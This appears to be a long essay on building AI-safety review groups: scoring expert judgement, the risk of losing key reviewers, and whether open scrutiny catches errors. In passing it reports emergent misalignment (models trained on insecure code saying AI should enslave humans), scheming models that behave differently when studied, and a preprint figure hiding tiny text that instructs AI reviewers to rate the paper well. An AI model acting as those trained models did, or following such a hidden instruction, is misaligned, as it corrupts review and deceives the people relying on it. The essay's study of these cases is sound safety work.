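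Medical journals have looked for credentials that predict good reviewing. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the careers of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. According to *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, academic rank, formal research training and grant funding do not predict how good a reviewer is. A company also cannot easily train whoever it appoints. One journal's self-teaching package had a slight benefit, which had disappeared after six months.

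Some research experience may still help people judge reliably. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* studied 76 people's judgements about the Great Barrier Reef. Participants who had published at least one paper or technical report judged their own uncertainty somewhat better than those who hadn't. Title, age and employer made no clear difference. A publication record may therefore be a reasonable entry requirement, but it is a bad way to rank people who meet it.

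The evidence on whether confidence indicates reliable judgement is mixed. DellaVigna and Pope found that confident forecasters were somewhat more accurate, as were those who put in more effort. But Kahneman and Klein warn that people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor, so weak but repetitive evidence makes them overconfident. Ten clean studies that share an untested assumption can have this effect.

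### Scoring experts on known answers

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for weighting experts' answers without regard to their credentials. Experts answer the questions the analyst cares about, along with test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Those who do well on the test questions get more weight on the others. Governments and researchers have used the method to assess nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

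For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should then fall below the lowest value, 45% between the lowest and middle values, 45% between the middle and highest values, and 5% above the highest value.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how the scoring works. Let p₁ to p₄ be these expected proportions, and s₁ to s₄ the proportions in which the answers to M questions actually fell. The analyst computes

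D = 2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the expert's record gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, using a standard approximation (the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). A score below 0.05 is a bad sign.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke added a score for informativeness, which rises as the ranges narrow. The score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of all plausible values that lies in band i. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and informativeness scores.

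Suppose three experts forecast what percentage of a safety gap each of ten training methods will close. The results in the table are invented, and experts with a calibration score below 0.05 get no weight.

| Expert | Typical low, middle and high values | Answers in the four bands | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 96% |
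| Overconfident | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0% |
| Vague | 10, 50, 90 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 4% |

For the moderate expert, D is 20 × (0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)), or about 0.89, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 83% of the time. The overconfident expert, who would probably sound the best informed of the three in a meeting, expected one answer in ten to fall outside the range, but six in ten did.

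Ten questions give only a rough score. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, two experts give identical ranges, but one of them gets the middle value exactly right on four questions. Because of how the method counts ties, the expert with the four exact answers scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into such differences and recommend at least 15 questions.

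### Do the scores predict anything?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collects 49 studies that had used the method since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, even though they had already been selected as experts in the subject.

To see whether the scores predict performance on new questions, the researchers set the weights using 80% of each study's questions and tested them on the rest. Combining the experts with these weights gave a higher combined score than weighting them equally in 42 of the 49 studies. The weighted combination was slightly worse calibrated on the new questions, but its narrower ranges made up for that.

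Some experts are better than others at judging what they don't know, and a short test can detect it. To check whether the differences between experts were luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts with no consistent skill. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled ones in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

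A short test is much less reliable for picking the single best person. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, the researchers tried every way of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. Choosing ten people from a hundred requires less precision than choosing a chief reviewer.

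Asking for ranges also helps when nobody scores the experts. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' middle values, the typical error was 1.46 times as large as when they combined the full ranges with equal weights.

### Can AI researchers predict which ideas will work?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave 25 researchers descriptions of pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which method in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. The 45 pairs covered five topics, including alignment. Five specialists judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), which is no better than chance.

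Picking the best specialist on each topic raised the figure to 60%, but Wen and colleagues chose these specialists using the same pairs they scored them on, and each topic had only about nine pairs. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would get 69% right on average. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any of the specialists could do the task, though it had too few pairs to show that none could.

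The specialists agreed with the majority of their panel 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, but Wen and colleagues instead compare the 75% with the agreement between conference reviewers.

The researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs. It got 64.4% of the 45 pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Models of the time without this training scored near chance. The trained model also got 63.6% right on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. The task therefore has some patterns that can be learned, and the model had seen the outcomes of far more comparisons than most people study closely. The specialists may have lacked Kahneman and Klein's second condition, enough practice with feedback. A company could give candidates a few hundred comparisons with immediate answers and see who improves.

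Experts also have trouble rating a single idea before anyone tries it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea for a new way of prompting language models. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system had written the other 24. Before the work began, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. When other reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from, the AI's ideas fell to 3.4 and the human ideas to 4.0. The final difference was small enough to be chance, but the AI's scores had clearly fallen further.

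For most measures, an idea's score before the experiment correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. Among the AI's ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. Part of the mismatch must come from different reviewers having different standards, but the written comments point to another cause. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed the method would work. Afterwards, they could see whether it did, and they noticed missing comparisons and badly chosen measures they had overlooked in the proposal.

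This is bad news mainly for steering, since a group that reads finished research has more to go on.

### Surprising results and hindsight

In 2025, researchers trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. Before publishing this finding, which they called emergent misalignment, the researchers described the experiment to other researchers and asked them to predict the result. Owain Evans, one of the team, told 80,000 Hours that the people in this "little survey" did not expect it. The follow-up study *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* calls this failure to predict the result an alarming gap in the field's understanding.

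According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, once the result was out, a number of people replied online that of course they had expected it. *Nature* published its referees' reports along with the paper, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. One referee found the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans very surprising and recommended publication. Another was not surprised, because earlier work had found a single internal direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. This referee still had substantial reservations after the authors revised the paper.

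The second referee may well have been able to predict the result, but nobody can tell now, because an explanation given afterwards is no evidence of foresight. To find out who has good judgement about such surprises, a company has to collect forecasts before the experiments finish. It also has to collect many, since someone who always predicts disaster will occasionally be the only one to get a surprising result right.

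### The 129 research decisions

Anthropic compared its researchers' judgement with its models' using sessions from early 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of these sessions, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour. Various Claude models were shown the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the step from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time.

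Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had made a questionable choice, so the 64% can't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' steps won only about 20% of the time. If all research decisions were of these two kinds, questionable choices would have to make up more than two-thirds of them before the model won more often than it lost. The judge was also a Claude model and may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because both models were tested on the same moments, but it shows progress only at spotting better steps where researchers had gone wrong.

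The set-up would make a good test for people. Candidates could read the record of a real investigation up to some point and write down what they would do next. The company would have to choose the stopping points at random, and the judges should not know which suggestion came from the original researcher. Even then, a judge who knows how the investigation ended may give a low score to a sensible step that happened not to produce a result.

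### A practical selection test

A company could combine several of these methods. Candidates would first review papers containing seeded errors, as the medical reviewers did. They would also review papers without errors, so that they couldn't do well by objecting to everything. Some of the errors should come from agents' real mistakes, such as keeping the luckiest of many training runs. The company could also train a model with a hidden flaw and have candidates look for it, which is closer to an alignment audit than reading a paper is.

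Researchers could be tested for consistency by having them judge the same paper twice, some weeks apart and with its surface details changed. Kahneman and Klein report that people often reach different conclusions when they see the same information again. In one study, a simple formula built to imitate each clinician's diagnoses was almost always more accurate than the clinician, apparently because the formula was consistent.

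Candidates would then forecast the results of experiments that have not finished. They would give ranges for some results, which the company could score with Cooke's method, and for others they would predict which of two methods will do better. Automated research can supply many of these questions because agents run so many experiments. The company would need about 150 comparisons between methods to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a candidate who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. At nine minutes each, these would take 23 hours. Twenty papers at four hours each would take another 80, so the whole test would last about two and a half working weeks.

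The highest scores will be partly due to luck. Suppose that candidates find 30% of errors on average, and that their true detection rates typically differ from this by ten percentage points. If the test contains 40 errors, luck will typically raise or lower a score by about seven points. A candidate who finds 50% probably has a true rate of around 43%. The company should expect its new group to do worse than it did on the test, and could test the leading candidates again with new material before appointing them.

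The last part of the test takes months. Each reviewer would record how likely it is that a finding will hold up, for example that a method will work on a production model as it did on small ones. The company would later check a random sample of the findings, including some that the reviewers rejected. If it checked only accepted findings, a reviewer who rejects a lot of sound work would look as good as one who doesn't.

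Even a delayed outcome can be wrong. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once, but the effect depended largely on differences in the length of the training responses. Once the researchers removed these differences, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned. Anyone who forecast a quick and lasting recovery would have scored well on the first experiment and badly on the second. The company should use outcomes that more than one team has reproduced, especially when a surprising result would change who gets the job.

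### Questions that have no answer yet

No test can score a candidate's judgement on the questions that matter most, such as whether the next model is scheming or whether the evidence for its safety is broad enough. The company needs the group because it doesn't know the answers to these questions. It has to assume that people who do well on questions with known answers will also do well on these.

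Cooke's method always relies on an assumption like this, and analysts try to keep the two sets of questions close. Hanea and Nane describe a study of a parasite that had begun to infect a species of oyster. There were no data on the parasite in that oyster, so the analysts tested the experts on the same parasite in another oyster, and on a related parasite in the same oyster. A company could similarly test its candidates on today's models before asking them about the next. But unlike a parasite, a scheming model might behave differently because someone is studying it.

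Hanea and Nane see no reason to believe that skill at one kind of judgement task carries over to another. They cite a couple of studies in which experts who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. An overall safety assessment requires judging that dependence, so skill at forecasting individual experiments may be the wrong qualification for it.

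The company can partly test this skill. It could ask candidates how likely two findings are to fail together, then try to replicate both. It could also give them ten sound papers and see who notices that all ten depend on one assumption. These tests would still use assumptions that somebody had already recognised.

A selection test also can't show how people will behave when their answer has serious consequences. A candidate loses nothing by reporting a planted error, but a reviewer who finds a real one may have to delay a release that colleagues have spent a year on. The company can check whether candidates have raised unwelcome objections in the past, though those who did so in private may have little evidence of it.

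The test is therefore better at ruling people out than at finding the right ones. The company has good reason to distrust an estimate of scheming from someone who is overconfident about experiments that finish next week. The group should ask those who pass for the reasons behind their estimates as well as the numbers. Kahneman and Klein observe that chess grandmasters couldn't see some of the patterns that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw, but could recognise that the two players were right once someone led them through the position. An alignment expert with an unusual insight should be able to lead colleagues through it in the same way, although the colleagues won't have a known outcome to check it against.

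## What happens when a key expert leaves?

A reviewer who passes every test of judgement may still resign, retire, fall ill or lose their job. Key-person risk is the danger that work fails because one person who understood it is gone. Software engineers measure it with the bus factor, the smallest number of people who would have to leave before a project stalls. Many engineers call this the truck factor, and *Knowledge Islands* (2024), which presents a tool that shows who knows which parts of a program, uses the terms interchangeably.

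### How likely is a gap?

Suppose a review group needs experts in ten areas, such as statistics, security and interpretability, and each expert independently has a 15% chance of leaving within a year. If each area has k experts, the chance that everyone in a given area leaves is 0.15^k, and the chance that at least one area loses all its experts is 1 − (1 − 0.15^k)^10. This is about 80% with one expert per area, about 20% with two and about 3% with three.

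Ten people can provide two experts for each of ten areas if everyone masters two. If the first person covers areas 1 and 2, the second covers 2 and 3, and so on until the tenth covers 10 and 1, the chance of losing an area is about 18%. But each member then has twice as much to keep up with.

Colleagues often leave together, though. They may object to the same decision, follow a manager to a new company or lose their jobs in the same reorganisation. Suppose each expert has a 60% chance of leaving in a crisis year, which happens one year in ten, and a 10% chance in any other year. The average annual chance of leaving is still 15%.

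| Experts per area | Chance of losing an area if experts leave independently | Chance with crisis years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 69% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 7.6% |

Crisis years slightly lower the risk for areas with one or two experts, because they concentrate many departures in a few bad years, but they raise it a lot for areas with three or four. With crisis years included, adding a third expert reduces the risk only from 18% to 10%, and about nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from those years. A crisis also tends to affect several areas at once. Even with three experts in each area, the group would lose two of its ten areas in an average crisis year.

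### Departures from OpenAI

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

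John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over the alignment work, but that August he left for Anthropic, where Leike had already gone. In one of its best-known projects, the Superalignment team had studied whether a weak model can train a stronger one, and Leike worked on the same problem again in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment. Some of the project's other researchers stayed at OpenAI and later published work on catching misbehaviour by reading models' written reasoning.

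The field kept much of the team's knowledge, but OpenAI lost a good part of it. A review group at OpenAI could still have read Leike's published work. It would have had more trouble asking him why the team had dropped an unpublished experiment, because he now worked for a competitor.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company responded.

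Kelvin Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no further details of what they had done.

Korbak reported being told that the firing was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July security incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

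Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Either way, OpenAI lost three safety researchers at once, including one who dealt with outside evaluators and one who worked on ensuring that models can still be monitored. Chan does not name anyone who took over their work.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, would discourage others from disagreeing openly. If they are right, a company can lose the benefit of an expert's judgement even when the expert stays. Counting the experts in each area would not reveal this loss.

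### Projects that depend on one or two people

In 1994, an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a made-up report of Guido van Rossum's death to the mailing list for Python, the programming language van Rossum created. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended so much on van Rossum.

*A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) retells this story and estimates the bus factor of 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The paper's program works out who knows each file from who created it and who has changed it since. It then removes developers one at a time, starting with the one who knows the most files, until fewer than half of the files have anyone left who knows them. Suppose one developer is the only person who knows 40 of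 a project's 100 files, and another is the only one who knows 25. Removing the first leaves 60 files covered, and removing the second as well leaves 35, so the bus factor is two.

The bus factor was one for 34% of the projects and two for another 31%. Linux had the highest, at 57. The researchers asked the projects' developers whether losing the people identified would cause trouble. Developers of 30 projects agreed at least partly, and developers of 27 disagreed. Most who gave a reason for disagreeing said that others could take over.

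The estimates depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program for installing other software, had a bus factor of 250 when the researchers included thousands of short installation recipes, but only two when they excluded them. The method also treats developers as knowing any code they submit. A developer who submits AI-written code may know much less about it, a problem that *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) investigates.

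A review group should measure its bus factor by counting the experts in the important area that has the fewest, because losing one specialist could leave nobody able to judge the test on which a release depends. This is stricter than counting how many people would have to leave before fewer than half of the areas were covered. For a group of ten specialists with one area each, the stricter measure gives a bus factor of one instead of six.

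A later study, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019), examined 1,932 popular projects. Of these, 315 (16%) had at some point lost all of their key developers, meaning that none of those developers had contributed for at least a year. Only 128 of the 315 recovered. In 86% of the recoveries, a single new key developer took over, so the project again depended on one person.

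A large team did not always help. The Point Cloud Library, which processes three-dimensional data, had six key developers. They all started in the project's first year, and all had stopped contributing by June 2015. Most of the work on the project was done before then.

A new key developer arrived within a year in 64% of the rescued projects, but the others took up to four years to recover. In about half of the recoveries, the new key developers had all contributed to the project before the old ones left. In a survey of 33 of the people who had taken over, the most common difficulties were lack of time and lack of access to the main copy of the code, and the most common help came from friendly and active project members.

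A company can remove some of these obstacles by paying a successor and granting them access on the first day. Two of the surveyed developers thought their projects were in little danger because a company backed them. But anyone can take over an open-source project, whereas much of what a review group knows is confidential, so its potential successors are mostly people the company already employs.

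### When a leading scientist dies

Researchers can use a scientist's sudden death to measure how much collaborators depended on that scientist. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. They compared these co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had lived. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% after the death and did not recover.

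Close and recent collaborators did not lose significantly more than the rest, so the need to replace a team member's skills cannot explain the whole decline. Co-authors who worked on similar subjects lost more, and the study attributes the decline to the loss of an irreplaceable source of ideas. Scientists seem to replace working relationships more easily. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* reports that the co-authors' collaboration networks developed much as they would have otherwise.

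An expert's death can also open their field to new people. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin) compared the narrow fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists had lived. After the death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers, so the increase made up for the decline within five years.

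Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the field before. Their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and mostly did not build on the dead scientist's work. Few of the eminent scientists had been in a position to block newcomers: only three had recently sat on panels awarding public grants, and three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

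This suggests that losing a dominant member could eventually expose assumptions that nobody in a review group had wanted to question. But a company may have to decide about a release within weeks, and newcomers took five years to make up for the lost papers. These studies also counted papers and citations rather than measuring whether a field became worse at finding its own errors, which matters more here.

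### Writing down the enormous theorem

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of symmetry, roughly as atoms are the building blocks of matter. Mathematicians spent decades proving that they had a complete list. About a hundred people contributed to the proof, which fills some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

According to Ronald Solomon's 2018 progress report, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, the original proof of the classification was scattered over hundreds of articles, some of which relied on others that nobody had published. In the early 1980s, Daniel Gorenstein and Richard Lyons decided to write a shorter, better organised version, and recruited Solomon to help. Gorenstein died in 1992. The first six volumes came out between 1994 and 2005, but the seventh not until 2018. Solomon hoped to finish all twelve by 2023.

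By 2015, perhaps four people, aged 66 to 71, still understood the whole proof, according to Scientific American's *Researchers Race to Rescue the Enormous Theorem before Its Giant Proof Vanishes*. One of them, Stephen Smith, said, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." They had trouble finding successors because many younger mathematicians saw the proof as finished and wanted to do something new. Inna Capdeboscq, one of the few who joined, had become interested in the subject in one of Solomon's classes.

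In October 2026, the company Axiom produced a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43 million lines of code in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work exposed a problem in a published argument for one of the main steps, and that they proved the step differently. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that Lyons and Solomon helped with the repair, which used a theory Solomon developed in 1976.

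Mathematicians no longer need those four experts to know that the theorem is true. The experts were still useful when the agents found a gap, though, and nobody learns why the proof works from 43 million lines of code. A review group could use the same approach for research that a computer can check, but it has no equivalent of Lean for deciding whether an honesty test's results are evidence about the next model. If the person who can judge that leaves, someone else has to learn how.

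### Sharing knowledge before someone leaves

The most reliable remedy is to make two people responsible for each important area. Both should read the work that a decision depends on and be able to defend the decision alone. If one person does all the reading and the other only signs, the company still depends on one expert. The two should also have different managers, and preferably different employers, so that they are less likely to leave in the same crisis. A university statistician who reviews part-time, for example, would be less likely to leave over a dispute inside the company and would not share its employees' financial interests.

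Written reasons make it easier to replace both of them. When Avelino and colleagues asked developers in 2015 what would help a project survive the loss of its main authors, 36 answers mentioned documentation, more than twice as many as mentioned any other measure. When reviewers make a decision, they should record which evidence settled it, which doubts remained and what result would change their minds. The history of the enormous theorem shows how long it can take to reconstruct an argument later, even for the people who made it. The company could test the records by asking someone who was not involved in an old case to use them to explain the decision.

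Records cannot capture everything an expert notices, so the company should also name a successor for each reviewer in advance. The successor could review some of the same papers as the expert, listing possible errors before the two compare notes. The open-source recoveries suggest choosing somebody who already contributes and giving them access early. Successors should do some of the work without AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and did not save much time.

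Rotating reviewers between areas spreads knowledge further. It also gives newcomers a chance to question what a dominant expert has taken for granted. But someone new to an area will probably miss errors that the previous reviewer would have caught. The company can limit this by moving only one of the two people responsible for an area at a time.

### Protecting reviewers from dismissal

None of these measures helps much if a company can remove everyone who objects to a release, but it must be able to dismiss a reviewer who leaks secrets or does careless work. One solution is to require the company to get each dismissal approved by an independent board that can see the confidential evidence. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, the board could hear both sides before the researchers left, and check whether they had broken a rule and whether the company applied that rule to others.

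The company could also agree to pause approvals in a dismissed reviewer's area until a qualified successor has read the open cases. Dismissing a reviewer would then delay a release instead of speeding it up. The drawback is that a bad reviewer would be harder to remove, so the board would need the power to lift the pause.

Bodkin and colleagues want similar protection for researchers who take part in comprehension audits. Failing an audit should not lead to disciplinary action or a worse performance review, and researchers should be protected from retaliation. These protections would make it easier for researchers to admit they do not understand a departed colleague's work, but would not protect a reviewer whom the company accuses of something else.

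### Two months to relearn

Bodkin and colleagues propose that when an expert leaves, the people who continue the work get a fixed period to show they understand it. They suggest two months for important systems. If auditors find a gap during the transition, the team can receive a conditional pass, which requires a current member to learn what is missing.

Without a deadline like this, a company might build for years on work that nobody understands. The deadline also reduces the chance that an area loses all its experts. In the example with two independent experts in each of ten areas, the yearly risk was about 20% if nobody replaced the people who left. If a qualified successor is always ready after two months, an area is left empty only when the second expert leaves within those two months, and the risk falls to about 8%.

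The deadline helps much less when each area has only one expert. On average, 1.5 of the ten experts would leave each year, so even if every successor needed only two months, areas would go without an expert for a total of three months a year. Successors would also find it harder to meet the deadline after a crisis, when several areas need them at once and the people who could have taught them have also left.

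Nobody has tested whether two months is enough to learn another researcher's area. In that time, nine agents (the number in Anthropic's April experiment) would work about 13,000 hours if they ran day and night. A review group should therefore apply a stricter rule than the one for research teams. Agents could continue their experiments in an area that has lost its last expert, but no result from it should count towards a release until a new reviewer has shown they understand the work.

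## Would open scrutiny catch what a small group misses?

A company that has lost its only expert in an area can still ask outsiders to check the work. It can give a few of them access to confidential evidence, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with METR, or it can rely on open scrutiny by publishing its claims and evidence for anyone to check. An internal group sees the most and can act soonest. Selected outsiders see what the company agrees to show them. The public sees only what the company releases, but it may include the one person who knows why an argument fails.

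Public readers catch things that official reviewers miss. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in research papers, found a hidden instruction in a preprint for AI reviewers to rate the paper well. It was in a figure, in tiny text that matched the colour of the graph. The same trick could fool a review group's AI checkers.

In another case that Retraction Watch covered, Sandra Grinschgl of the University of Bern noticed that the bars in a psychology paper's chart did not match their numerical labels. The paper was about how using AI affects people's confidence at work, and *Time* had already written about it. The journal later retracted the paper because its author would not share the data with the editors.

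### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, mostly to repair proofs or correct and clarify statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch he suspected people would find more errors.

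OpenAI had not fully checked the manuscripts before releasing them. In introductory notes quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), it said they were at different stages of verification and warned that some of the results without a computer-checkable version in Lean might have problems.

A proof checker such as Lean rejects a proof that a sign error has made invalid. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

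The quick withdrawal does not show that open scrutiny worked. An outside reader may have spotted the wrong sign, or OpenAI may have found it in its own continuing checks. The fact that OpenAI withdrew only 0.4% of the manuscripts also means little, because hardly anyone can check a long proof in a day. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

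Readers will also divide their attention unevenly among 722 papers. A proof of a famous conjecture attracts specialists who have worked on it for years, while a minor lemma may attract nobody, even if other papers depend on it. Likewise, in alignment research, many people would read a paper announcing that a model is safe, but few would check the code that scored one of its honesty tests.

### Mistakes in work that everyone trusted

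Experts can read a paper for years without any of them checking it closely. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, describes two such cases from his own career in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014).

In the first case, several groups of mathematicians had studied one of Voevodsky's papers in seminars since 1993 and used it in their work. He did not discover that a key lemma was wrong until 1999–2000, when he lectured on the subject and Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. A weaker lemma turned out to be enough for all the applications. Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument resembles ones they know to be correct.

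In this case, one expert reading closely did better than years of public access, which supports using a small review group. But its members would have to be as thorough as Deligne, even with authors they trust. That could become hard with agents' papers, because they will often resemble earlier papers that turned out to be sound.

Voevodsky's second case shows that a correct public criticism can fail to persuade. In 1998, the mathematician Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that the main result of a paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov was false. Simpson did not identify the mistake in their proof, so it was unclear which side was wrong. Until 2013, Voevodsky remained sure that he and Kapranov were right. A company facing a similar objection to a safety result could not wait 15 years, so someone would need the authority to hold back a release until reviewers had resolved the objection.

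Some work is too long for even a dedicated team to check fully. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers usually stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. A journal appointed twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but they could not check all the calculations and had run out of energy to continue.

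From 2003 to 2014, Hales then led a project to write a proof that a computer could check completely. A revision published during that time listed errors in the original, though none was fatal. The referees' 99% certainty was reasonable, but a company could not reduce the remaining doubt by adding a few more referees of the same kind. The company should publish formal proofs for claims that a proof checker can handle and save its experts for other work.

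### Why strangers broke SIKE but missed Heartbleed

Cryptographers publish their encryption schemes in full and invite others to break them, because they have little reason to trust a scheme that nobody has attacked.

SIKE was an encryption scheme meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was based on an idea from 2011, and Microsoft had offered up to $50,000 for breaking small versions of the scheme. In July 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology kept SIKE as a candidate for standardization. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium posted *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. Their program recovered a secret key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core.

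The attack used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Specialists in this kind of encryption, including the scheme's designers, had missed its relevance for eleven years, although all the information they needed was public. The connection was made by people who knew a different part of geometry. Critics of a small review group worry about this kind of error.

Openness worked here partly because the claim was precise. SIKE's designers claimed that nobody could recover the key in a reasonable time, so one working program was enough to refute them. Researchers who break a well-known scheme also gain prestige. A claim that a model is honest is harder to refute, since a company can dismiss one example of lying as unrepresentative. Companies could make their claims easier to challenge by stating in advance what result would refute them.

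The Heartbleed flaw shows what happens when few people check a piece of code. The flaw was in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. A computer could send a server a short message, state its length and ask for it back. The server did not check that the stated length was correct. If an attacker sent one word but claimed it was 64 kilobytes long, the server filled the rest of its reply with whatever was in its memory, which could include passwords and secret keys.

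One developer wrote the OpenSSL code that contained the Heartbleed flaw, and another reviewed it. Anyone could read the code after that, but the flaw remained in released versions from March 2012 until April 2014, when a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently. By then, it affected about half a million websites. OpenSSL had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Many companies depended on the software, and presumably each assumed that somebody else was checking it.

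Researchers broke the SIKE encryption scheme before it became a standard, but others found the Heartbleed bug two years after the code containing it was released. A review group should therefore count public access as a check only when it knows that someone competent has read the work.

### Giving people the data and a day

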